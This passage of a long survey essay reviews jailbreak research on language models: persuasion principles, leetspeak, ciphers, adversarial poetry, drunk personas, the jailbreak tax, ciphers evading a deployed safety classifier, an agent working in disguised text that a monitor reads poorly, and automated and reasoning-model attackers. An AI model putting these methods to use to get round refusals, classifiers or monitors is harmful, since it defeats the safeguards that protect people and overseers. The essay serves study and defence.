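Other researchers have had mixed results with the probes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to detect injected instructions on a Qwen and a Gemma model. They scored from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This version was exploratory and measured resemblance to the system role, so it is a weak test of the original finding. Still, the scores suggest that a probe that explains one attack well may be only fair at detecting others.

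Ye and colleagues accept that a company could train its models to recognise imitated reasoning, and that this would work up to a point. But they argue that a model that can't tell its own reasoning from a copy would have to rely less on both, which would make its real reasoning less useful.

A persona prompt changes which character the model speaks as, while role confusion concerns which speaker the model attributes the text it reads to. In both cases, the model relies on how a text sounds where its developers would like it to rely on labels or rules. The probes could also help explain how dividers work. If a row of symbols works by making the text after it look like another speaker's words, the role probabilities should change at the divider, which anyone with an open model could check.

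### Persuasion

A request can also be socially persuasive. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion that one of them, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had described in people. They asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, for help making six regulated drugs or drug ingredients.

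For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They tested 3 models, 6 substances, 7 principles and both prompt types, running each combination 500 times for a total of 126,000 conversations. Overall, compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the prompts that used a principle.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
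|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the model has already agreed to something similar | 47% | 83% |
| Unity: the request comes from someone close | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof: other people do it | 57% | 76% |
| Authority: an expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity: time is short | 54% | 63% |
| Liking: the request includes praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity: the user has done a favour | 24% | 31% |

All 21 pairings of a model and a principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Penn Today reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a request came from a woman the model had "never seen before", and 66% when it came from "your sister".

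The 35% rate for the control prompts is a baseline, but it doesn't show how models respond to drug questions in general, because Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. A nudge should matter most for such borderline requests, and the same nudge may do nothing for a request that a model always refuses.

The commitment test produced the largest effect, but its result is also the hardest to interpret. The persuasive version included an earlier question and the model's answer to it, while the control went straight to the request. The model may have complied to be consistent, as a person would, or it may have continued a conversation that already contained one helpful answer about chemistry. A control with an earlier answer on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations. The researchers warn against ranking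 the principles because the effects depended so much on how they worded each prompt.

Their explanation for the overall result is close to the one for personas. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts and do favours for relatives, and a model trained on it learns what usually follows. Later training rewards the model for being polite and cooperative. An earlier study by most of the same team, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a bigger rise in compliance with GPT-4o mini, from 33% to 72%, partly because one of the requests was only to insult the user. The newer models sometimes recognised the persuasion attempt, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". Reasoning reduced the effect of persuasion but didn't remove it.

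### Can intuition about tone be measured?

Pliny described a sense of how a model will process an input. The work on roles suggests that this sense might track how a text sounds. If models respond to that, someone who has read thousands of their answers could learn to recognize what sounds right, but might be unable to explain it. The rewording experiment shows that this skill could make a large difference.

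But the same experiments suggest that this skill is not limited to people. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a language model wrote the imitations from a few examples, and the researchers sent each one once, without revising it. Shah and colleagues automated the invention of personas in 2023, though people were still better at it then. The principles in the persuasion study come from a popular book, and Meincke told Penn Today that people "may not need to be computer security experts" to get models to misbehave.

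Unlike a jailbreaker's intuition, the probes require access to the model's activations, so they can't be used through the chat window of a commercial product. Ye and colleagues have tried them only on open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. The probes also measure only role, and a prompt may sound exactly like the user and still fail because the model recognises the request as harmful. Kirch and colleagues found that signs of success for some jailbreak methods predicted success poorly for others, and role probabilities may generalise just as poorly.

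Researchers could ask experienced jailbreakers to guess which of a set of unfamiliar prompts would work on an open model, then compare their guesses with the probe's. If the people and the probe mostly picked the same prompts, the jailbreakers' intuition would largely be a feeling for roles. If the people did better, they would know something the probe doesn't detect, and their correct guesses would be a good place to look for it. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

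## Why does leetspeak get past a refusal, and what does it cost?

Leetspeak is much older than chatbots. *Local Translation Services for Neglected Languages* (2021) suggests it may have been one of the first attacks on automatic filters. A person can read "g4rd3n" easily, but a program that searches for the exact string "garden" misses it. The trick still works on simple filters. In one case from *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), the gaming platform's chat filter replaced a player's message with hash signs, so the player typed "what's your" and then "n@me".

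A capable language model can interpret leetspeak almost as well as a person can, and language models don't search for exact strings. Leetspeak can therefore get past a refusal only if the model interprets the request correctly but doesn't treat it like the same request in plain spelling.

### What respelling does to the tokens

There is no standard leetspeak. *Broken-Token* (2025), a paper on detecting disguised prompts, uses a common version that swaps nine letters for digits, including 4 for A, 3 for E, 6 for G and 7 for T. It turns "water the garden" into "w473r 7h3 64rd3n". The splits below are illustrative and leave out the spaces:

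| Text | Possible split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| water the garden | water · the · garden | 3 |
| w473r 7h3 64rd3n, digits in groups | w · 473 · r · 7 · h · 3 · 64 · rd · 3 · n | 10 |
| w473r 7h3 64rd3n, digits one by one | w · 4 · 7 · 3 · r · 7 · h · 3 · 6 · 4 · rd · 3 · n | 13 |

The leetspeak rows differ because tokenizers split numbers differently. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025, *TokSuite*), so "1337", leetspeak for "leet", becomes "133" and "7". Other tokenizers separate every digit.

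The respelling keeps none of the three original tokens. Even changing only the capitals can replace many of the tokens in a sentence. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives the example of changing "This is a string, or is it?" to "this Is a sTRIng, or is It?". With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2, the count rises from 9 tokens to 13, and the two versions share only "a", "or" and the punctuation.

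A capable model can still recover the meaning, probably because its original training text contained plenty of leetspeak and misspelling, and because the surrounding words narrow down the possibilities. Zheng and colleagues found similar robustness when they split ordinary words in unusual ways. The model still has to guess sometimes, since a 1 can stand for either I or L, and heavier leetspeak has more of these ambiguities.

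Small models often misread leetspeak. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, interpreted "573p-by-573p", which is leetspeak for "step-by-step", as an image size of 573 by 573 pixels.

### Does a model that reads leetspeak still refuse?

The pixel mistake comes from *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026), which counts misreadings separately from refusals. Most studies record only whether the answer was harmful, so a model that misunderstands a request looks just as safe as one that refuses it.

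Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests with the help of a language model and produced seven versions of each, including plain English, leetspeak with two emojis, and Base64. Maddula then ran all 2,100 prompts on five small open models. Across these models, leetspeak reduced harmful answers from 22.9% to 2.4%, but the models misread 36.5% of the leetspeak prompts. Maddula reported a sixth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, separately because part of its run used different settings.

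| Model | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, leetspeak | Leetspeak prompts misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 8.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.0% |

Mistral could hardly read leetspeak, which is the only reason it looks much safer there. Of the 47 leetspeak prompts that it didn't clearly misread, it gave harmful answers to 25, or 53%. GPT-OSS is the best example of a model that understood leetspeak and still refused, with safe responses to 94% of the leetspeak prompts. Gemma 2 also seems to have understood nearly all of them, and it gave fewer harmful answers than in plain English.

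Leetspeak was a poor jailbreak on all six models, including those that could decode it. We would expect this if a model converts "64rd3n" into something close to its usual representation of "garden" and the refusal depends on that representation. The result also fits older results from Wei and colleagues, where leetspeak did little better than plain English.

The labels have some problems. A short refusal counted as safe even if the model had understood only part of the request. The judge model also found too many misreadings. A person checked 29 of them from the leetspeak, Base64 and mixed prompts and agreed with 19. The leetspeak versions all had emojis, so the effect of the spelling alone is uncertain.

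*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) tested leetspeak by respelling sensitive phrases in code comments and asking models to analyse the code. The respelling affected whether the models recognised the phrases, but didn't lead them to plan any harmful action.

### How much decoding each disguise needs

Leetspeak is only one way to hide a request's usual wording. Other disguises exploit the same gap, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation, but they demand different things from the model:

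| Disguise | "Water the garden" | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | w473r 7h3 64rd3n | Guess some letters from context |
| Cipher (ROT13) | jngre gur tneqra | Apply a rule to every letter |
| Rare language | Rhowch ddŵr i'r ardd (Welsh) | Know the language |
| Verse | The roses bow, the earth is dry. / What should I fetch before they die? | Work out what the images mean |

Ciphers remove nearly all the clues that make leetspeak readable. A model must have learned the rule or work it out, and one decoding error can change a word. In Maddula's tests, the five models misread 65.6% of the Base64 prompts and gave harmful answers to only 0.1%. Several wrote that they had decoded the message, then answered a different question. Mistral gave a recipe for tomato sauce, and Gemma 3 planned a pineapple-themed birthday party.

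*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, an early cipher study by Yuan and colleagues, used codes such as Morse, which models had learned from their original training. A cipher is useful to an attacker only if the model is capable enough to read it, so better models seemed to create a new weakness.

Around the same time, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare online. A model doesn't have to decode a translated request, but it can understand only the languages that its original training covered. An attacker would do best with a language that the model understands well but that its safety training hardly included. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are old.

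Verse needs no decoding in this sense. The words are ordinary and the tokens are common, but the request is indirect.

### Adversarial poetry

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and tested them on 25 models from nine companies. Each poem set a scene through metaphor and ended with an explicit instruction. The researchers sent every poem once, with no follow-up messages.

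On average, the poems got harmful answers 62% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all of them, and GPT-5 nano gave none. Because there were only 20 poems, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether the effect depended on their own skill as poets. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, turn them into verse, using five of the handwritten poems as style examples. These poems are the better test because each has a prose original for comparison. Three judge models labelled the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

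| Company | Harmful answers, prose | Harmful answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

A fixed procedure therefore produced much of the effect, and a poet contributed only the five examples. Verse was far more effective than leetspeak, though the two studies used different models and requests.

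Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often resisted better, though the company that trained a model mattered more than its size. On the handwritten poems, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 10%, GPT-5 mini to 5% and GPT-5 nano to none. They suggested that small models may fail to interpret the metaphors, or may refuse when uncertain. The pattern reversed for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, whose smaller version gave harmful answers to 23% of the converted poems and whose larger version did so for 9%.

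### What does the work in a poem?

Some of the same researchers tried to find out which part of a poem weakens refusals. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave harmful answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the poems. In 30 matching pairs, they removed features such as rhyme or alliteration from the poems or added them to the prose.

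No single feature was essential. Removing one, or adding it to prose, changed the outcome only about 16% of the time. Taking out the rhyme made the model refuse 5 of 30 poems that had worked before. With rhyme added to prose, the model answered 7 of 30 requests it had refused, but the researchers found that this was because they had replaced obviously harmful words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme, not because of the rhyme itself.

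Putting the harmful words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the results consistently. The model's refusals seem to have depended heavily on particular words, which the poems mostly avoided. Leetspeak gets past a simple filter in a similar way, but it changes only the spelling, so a model that can decode it still recovers the harmful word, whereas a poem may never contain that word.

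Sorokoletova and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's attention patterns, which record how much it draws on each earlier token. The classifiers distinguished poems from prose almost perfectly, but were much worse at predicting which prompts in either form would succeed. So a prompt's unusual form can be detectable in a model's attention patterns without making the model any more likely to refuse.

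### Models that write like drunk people

A jailbreak can also change the style of the answer. Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere first posted *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* in January 2026, and the University of New South Wales publicised it in September. The researchers tried three ways to make five older models write like drunk people. The first was an ordinary persona prompt that asked for spelling mistakes and random remarks. The second was to train the models on more than 57,000 drunk messages from the internet, and the third was to reward them for producing similar text.

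Only the persona prompt is a jailbreak of the kind discussed so far, because the training methods change the model itself, which someone typing into a chat window can't do. Joshi told Help Net Security that "all the numbers and the weights within the models get updated" (Markovic, 2026, *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets*).

GPT-4 complied with 21% of 100 harmful requests when prompted to act drunk and 41% after training on drunk messages. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 31% and 51%. Mistral 7B complied more often when prompted (90%) than after training (74%).

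Shetty and colleagues concluded that drunkenness has an effect beyond bad spelling, but their comparisons are mixed. GPT-3.5 complied with 45% of requests under the drunk prompt and 26% under a prompt that asked for normal answers with many typing errors, which supports their conclusion. But Llama 2 complied with 31% under the drunk prompt and 44% under the typing-error prompt. Training on ordinary conversations with added typing errors also weakened refusals. It was less effective than training on drunk messages for two models but more effective for Mistral, at 85% against 74%.

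Asking for messy writing may be enough to weaken refusals in some old models. Safety training probably contains few misspelled refusals, and a refusal in perfect English would break the instruction to write messily.

Strange spelling can also cause the judge, a separate classifier that labels answers as harmful or safe, to misjudge them. In an example in *UniComp* (2026), someone asked a model to reply in leetspeak to a question about harmful pranks. The model refused in garbled spelling, and the judge marked the refusal as harmful. Some harmful answers were marked as safe because they had no punctuation or came in a data format. Success rates for stylised answers can therefore be too high or too low.

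### The jailbreak tax

Even if a disguised request gets an answer, the answer may be worse than usual. A model that has to decode a cipher and stay in character has more chances to make a mistake. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is usually calculated as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ normal accuracy)

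If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the tax is 1 − 60/80 = 25%.

Harmful answers are hard to grade for accuracy, so Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. Some attacks had almost no effect on accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 91%. The most successful jailbreaks didn't consistently reduce accuracy the least or the most. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 didn't lose less accuracy either, which suggested that the loss would persist as models improved.

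### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

In May 2026, four Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Nineteen were ciphers, ranging from leetspeak to schemes that hide letters in chess moves or number sequences. The other nine used methods such as role-play and adversarial suffixes. Most of the 28 came from experienced red teamers, many of them in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and the rest came from academic papers.

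The researchers used harmless multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks in place of harmful requests. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score. An attacker would also look for the best wording, so this estimates the tax more realistically than using the same wording every time.

On average, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum effort before answering.

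| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal / jailbroken | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal / jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% / 39.1% | 92.4% / 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% / 55.1% | 89.9% / 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% / 32.7% | 71.9% / 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% / 37.5% | 66.7% / 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% / 39.7% | 97.0% / 73.2% |

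Nearly two thirds of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. Without that benchmark, its average loss would be about 3.5%. The extra thinking also lowered the loss, since the accuracy figures for Opus 4.6 without it imply an average loss of about 11%, almost the same as for Opus 4.5.

The ability to decode explains much of the gap between models. In answers to GPQA Diamond from three of the models, decoding success and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely lowered the stronger models' accuracy, but a few of the most elaborate ciphers were difficult for every model.

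Jailbreaks usually reduced accuracy more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where a model mostly has to recall facts. Small errors in decoding may build up over several steps of reasoning, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this. Five benchmarks are too few to be sure of the pattern.

The more tokens a jailbreak added, the more accuracy the models lost (a rank correlation of 0.69). How surprising the tokens were to a model had no clear relationship with the loss. If the difficulty of decoding depends mostly on length, a short leetspeak prompt should reduce accuracy only slightly, even though it looks odd.

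### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used different models and, perhaps more importantly, different attacks. The worst losses in the work by Nikolić and colleagues came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. A rewrite can change the question or drop a detail, and even a more capable target model can't recover what is missing. A cipher keeps all the information, so a model that is better at decoding can recover the whole request. The loss from ciphers should therefore shrink as models improve, though this may not be true of careless rewriting.

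Zhu and colleagues probably underestimate how much leetspeak degrades a model's answers in practice. Their answer choices were in plain text, so a model that couldn't decode a question could still guess from the choices. When an attacker needs a long written answer, the model has no choices to guess from.

The researchers also ran a small test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked through longer biology tasks as an agent, using tools and assistants. By default, the agent decoded the instructions once and then did everything in plain text, which a monitor could easily read. When the researchers told it to keep working in the disguised form, nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, lowered its scores by an average of 40%. Morse code lowered them by 60.7% and ROT13 by only 1.7%. The agent often slipped back into plain text, so these results are rough at best.

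### Getting past the classifier

A jailbreak that preserves the model's capability is of little use if a safeguard classifier blocks it. Zhu and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and ran the resulting conversations through Anthropic's deployed classifier. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got through. Complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third. One automated attack evaded it at least 92% of the time and reduced capability by less than 5%.

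The trade-off for ciphers probably arises because the classifier and the main model read the same text. A cipher that is easy for the model is usually easy for the classifier too, so an attacker needs a harder one to get past the classifier, and then the model starts making mistakes. This protection will weaken if companies improve their main models faster than their classifiers, because there will be more ciphers that only the main model can read.

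### Do stronger models make disguise more dangerous?

Stronger models decode more, which helps the attacker, but they may also be better at recognising a harmful request in disguise. Both effects fit into one formula:

P(harmful answer) = P(model understands) × P(model answers, given that it understands)

Suppose a weak chatbot is trained to refuse questions about watering gardens. When these questions are written in a cipher, it understands 20% of them and answers half of those, so it gives a forbidden answer 10% of the time. A stronger chatbot understands all of them. If it also answers half, the rate rises to 50%, but if it answers only 4%, the rate falls to 4%.

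Early evidence was discouraging, since GPT-3.5 was safer than GPT-4 against Base64 prompts because it had trouble reading them. More recent evidence on simple disguises is more encouraging. GPT-OSS 20B read leetspeak and still refused, and Franco's fixed templates, which included ciphers, almost always failed on recent Claude models.

Capability doesn't guarantee this result, though. Mistral 7B understood almost every harmful request in plain English and answered 91% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro could interpret verse well enough to answer all 20 handwritten poems. A stronger model is more likely to understand a disguised request, but its developers still have to train it to refuse the request once it understands it. In leading models, that training seems to work better against simple respelling than against requests that avoid the usual harmful words altogether.

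### Where plain leetspeak stands now

Leetspeak on its own is now a weak jailbreak. Strong models read it with almost no loss of accuracy, and the capable models in Maddula's tests usually refused requests written in it. Nobody seems to have published a separate success rate for plain leetspeak on the newest commercial models, but it is unlikely to be high, since ciphers and other fixed templates have low rates. Leetspeak is also one of the simplest ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested, so it is probably among the many that Anthropic's classifier nearly always caught.

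The broken tokens also make leetspeak easy to spot. "Water the garden" has 16 characters and 3 tokens, or about 5.3 characters per token, while the ten-token leetspeak version has 1.6. *Broken-Token* proposes a filter that uses this ratio, so the filter doesn't have to decode the prompt. With the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, the ratio separated leetspeak from ordinary prompts slightly more clearly than it separated Base64 from them.

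Leetspeak may be more useful as one part of a longer prompt, as in Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak. It can hide a word from a crude filter without making the answer much worse, while another part tries to stop the model from refusing.

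## Can a procedure find jailbreaks as well as a skilled person?

A jailbreak like Pliny's for GPT-4o has several parts, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each part. A skilled person uses experience to narrow them down. A program can try thousands of combinations, keep whatever works and make variations of it. If such a program does as well as the person, the claim that no written procedure can match a skilled jailbreaker is false.

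### How automated search works

Most automated attacks repeat four steps, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls propose, score, select and update. The program proposes candidate prompts, sends them to the target model and scores the results. It then selects the most promising candidates and uses them to update its next proposals. People who jailbreak by hand repeat the same steps, using memory and judgement instead of code.

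The best-known early program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from 2023. It needs white-box access, and it produces adversarial suffixes like those in the research on the refusal direction. The attacker chooses some opening words that would normally lead into a helpful answer. The program then looks for a suffix, x, that makes those words likely, by making this "loss" as small as possible:

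L(x) = −∑ log p(tᵢ | request, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

In this formula, tᵢ is the token at position i in the chosen opening, p is the model's probability for that token given all the earlier text, and ∑ adds the terms for every position. For the imaginary chatbot that refuses questions about watering gardens, an opening of two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 has a loss of about 3.0. If a new suffix raises the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 1.1, so the program keeps that suffix.

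The gradient is calculated from the model's weights and estimates how each possible change to the suffix would affect the loss. The program tests the changes that look best, keeps the one that lowers the loss most and starts again. A typical run for a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps of 512 tests each, or 256,000 tests. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable on language models, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect.

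PAIR and TAP, also from 2023, need only black-box access. Both have one language model reword a prompt for another while a judge scores each answer, like the program that Yu and colleagues used on failed prompts from their user study. TAP also explores several versions at once and drops the weak ones. The resulting prompts are ordinary prose, much closer to what a person would write.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on nine older models and found that the most successful was LAA, a program that uses random search. Its average success rate was 87%, compared with 62% for AIM, the best of the three handwritten prompts. But LAA, like several other programs in the study, starts from a prompt that people wrote. Its lead over AIM therefore shows that a program can improve human work, but not that it could succeed without that work.

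### Random variation and many tries

Best-of-N is simpler still. A program makes random changes to a request, such as swapping capitals or shuffling letters, and sends one version after another until the model gives a harmful answer. It learns nothing from its failures. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of tries, N, roughly according to a power law:

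−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model. With the invented values a = 3 and b = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Tries per request | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Progress slows because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the gardening chatbot answers one question 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. After 100 tries at each, it has almost certainly answered the first at least once, but there is only about a 10% chance that it has answered the second. As the tries continue, hard requests make up a growing share of those still unanswered.

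The 2024 paper used the power law to forecast results from a tenth of the tries. Later work has made such forecasts look less reliable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that a speed-up other researchers had reported at large N could come from the limited size of their datasets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the tries must also differ from one another. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one try.

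Best-of-N uses no intuition, but it can still beat a good jailbreaker who stops after 20 prompts. A comparison between people and programs therefore means little unless it includes the number of tries each made.

### What replaced the early programs

Newer programs put much stronger models inside the same loop. For one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the candidates. The program gave it a selection of earlier attempts, along with the target's responses and a critic model's scores from 1 to 10. The program also stored a varied collection of good candidates so that the search didn't keep refining a single idea.

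Another attack used reinforcement learning, which changes the attacking model's weights after each round of successes and failures. This is closer to how a person improves with practice. Against one defence, the attacker did badly at first, stumbled on a few partial successes and then refined them quickly. Someone who saw only the final prompts might well have thought the attacker had an intuitive feel for the target.

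Nasr and colleagues tested attacks of these kinds on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero, largely because the tests used fixed lists of old prompts or weak programs and so underestimated what both people and programs can do.

### People against programs

The largest set of records comes from Crucible, a site where people solve security puzzles by attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users automated at least part of the attack in 347 user-challenge pairs, about 5% of the total. They eventually solved the challenge in 69.5% of these pairs, compared with 47.6% of the pairs in which users worked entirely by hand.

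The programs' apparent advantage could come entirely from making more attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, while 472 would almost always produce one.

The labels made this worse. Mulla and colleagues had no record of who used a program, so they inferred it, partly from the number of requests. Sessions with more than 1,000 requests were initially labeled "automated" and those with 10 or fewer "manual". Someone who typed three prompts and lost interest would count as a manual failure. People who write attack programs are probably also more experienced and more determined than the average visitor.

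When people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated attacks. Mulla and colleagues warn that this comparison is also biased, because people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. In their examples of the two styles, a program failed 613 times before a slightly misspelled word worked, and a person solved a different challenge on the 12th attempt by turning the request into a riddle. Most of the challenges involved getting a model to reveal a secret or misuse a tool, so they tested skills related to jailbreaking rather than jailbreaking in the strict sense.

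Nasr and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They offered $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people attacked AI agents protected by various defences. On a selected set of challenges, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the people succeeded on all of them. The participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

But the 100% is the share of challenges that at least one participant beat, so a typical participant may have done much worse than the program. The contest was also about prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the jailbreak defences only with automated attacks, which succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, so there is no human score to compare.

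Automated attacks can raise their score without finding a real jailbreak, a problem a person would usually notice. In one case, the attacking program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing any real flaw in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand for this reason. Even a fully automatic search needs someone to define success and check for such shortcuts.

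Skilled people can still break strong systems. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every leading system it tested, though the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Hours of expert work are expensive, so attackers have good reason to automate it.

### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

An obvious way to automate that work is to ask a reasoning model to do it. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four such models a harmful goal and general instructions, then let each hold conversations of up to ten turns with nine target models, without human intervention. The attackers could plan in reasoning hidden from the targets and adapt to each reply, much as a person does in a "soft" jailbreak.

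The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of 70 harmful requests got the worst possible harm score at least once across 36 pairings of an attacker with a target, not that 97% of conversations worked. DeepSeek-V3 reached the worst score on 90% of the requests and GPT-4o on 61%, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so on only two requests (2.86%) after facing all four attackers.

The choice of attacker mattered just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got the worst score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen often told the target its persuasive strategy, and sometimes switched roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

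Hagendorff and colleagues also tried an attacker without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3, on a smaller set of requests. Only 4 of 900 answers (0.4%) got the worst score. The comparable figure in the main experiment is the share of individual answers with that score, which ranged from 2.3% to 7.9% depending on the subject. Reasoning seems to have helped a lot, but much less than comparing 97% with 0.4% suggests.

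The attacking models showed little originality. Their strategies largely matched the ones in their instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing. They used flattery or tried to build rapport in 85% of their messages, and presented requests as educational or research questions in 69%. The study had no human jailbreakers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models equalled a skilled person, but it does show that they can supply a fair amount of the skill an inexperienced person lacks.

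How long this works may depend on whether the attacking model is more capable than the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Models that scored higher on the social science parts of a general knowledge test also tended to be better attackers, which fits the evidence that persuasion matters. An automated attack can switch to a more capable model, but people can't upgrade themselves in the same way, so human jailbreakers may also succeed less often as target models improve.

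### The closest thing to a direct test

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest to directly comparing an expert with a blind procedure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak components from papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. These were 23 ways to present a request, 21 additions such as personas, 17 transformations such as ciphers, and 6 follow-up messages. They adapted most of the published techniques because companies tend to block exact copies. The components allow more than 100 million valid combinations.

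The random search drew 1,000 of these combinations without regard to what usually works. One experienced red teamer then chose another 500 from the same components. Both sets covered the 23 ways of presenting a request about evenly, so the expert could not keep repeating a favourite.

Every combination went through the same three stages, separately for each model and each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It first had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones. The survivors then had to meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak on all 72 requests in the area. These were the results in July 2026:

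| | Random search | Expert's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 1,000 | 500 |
| Universal for Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Universal for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Universal for Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal for GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random search had twice as many combinations as the expert, but the expert found 6 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and 13 times as many for Gemini. Per combination, the expert's success rate was 12 times higher for Grok and 26 times higher for Gemini. The automated judge was more likely to miss a success than to count a failure as one, so the true counts are probably somewhat higher for both.

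This is the best evidence that experience helps. The expert's jailbreaks were also more versatile, often working in three or more areas, while most of the random ones worked in just one. However, the expert kept reusing the same trusted additions, so many of the 385 successful prompts must be variations on each other rather than separate discoveries.

### What did the expert know?

Timm and colleagues tried to find out by measuring each component's "lift" in the random search:

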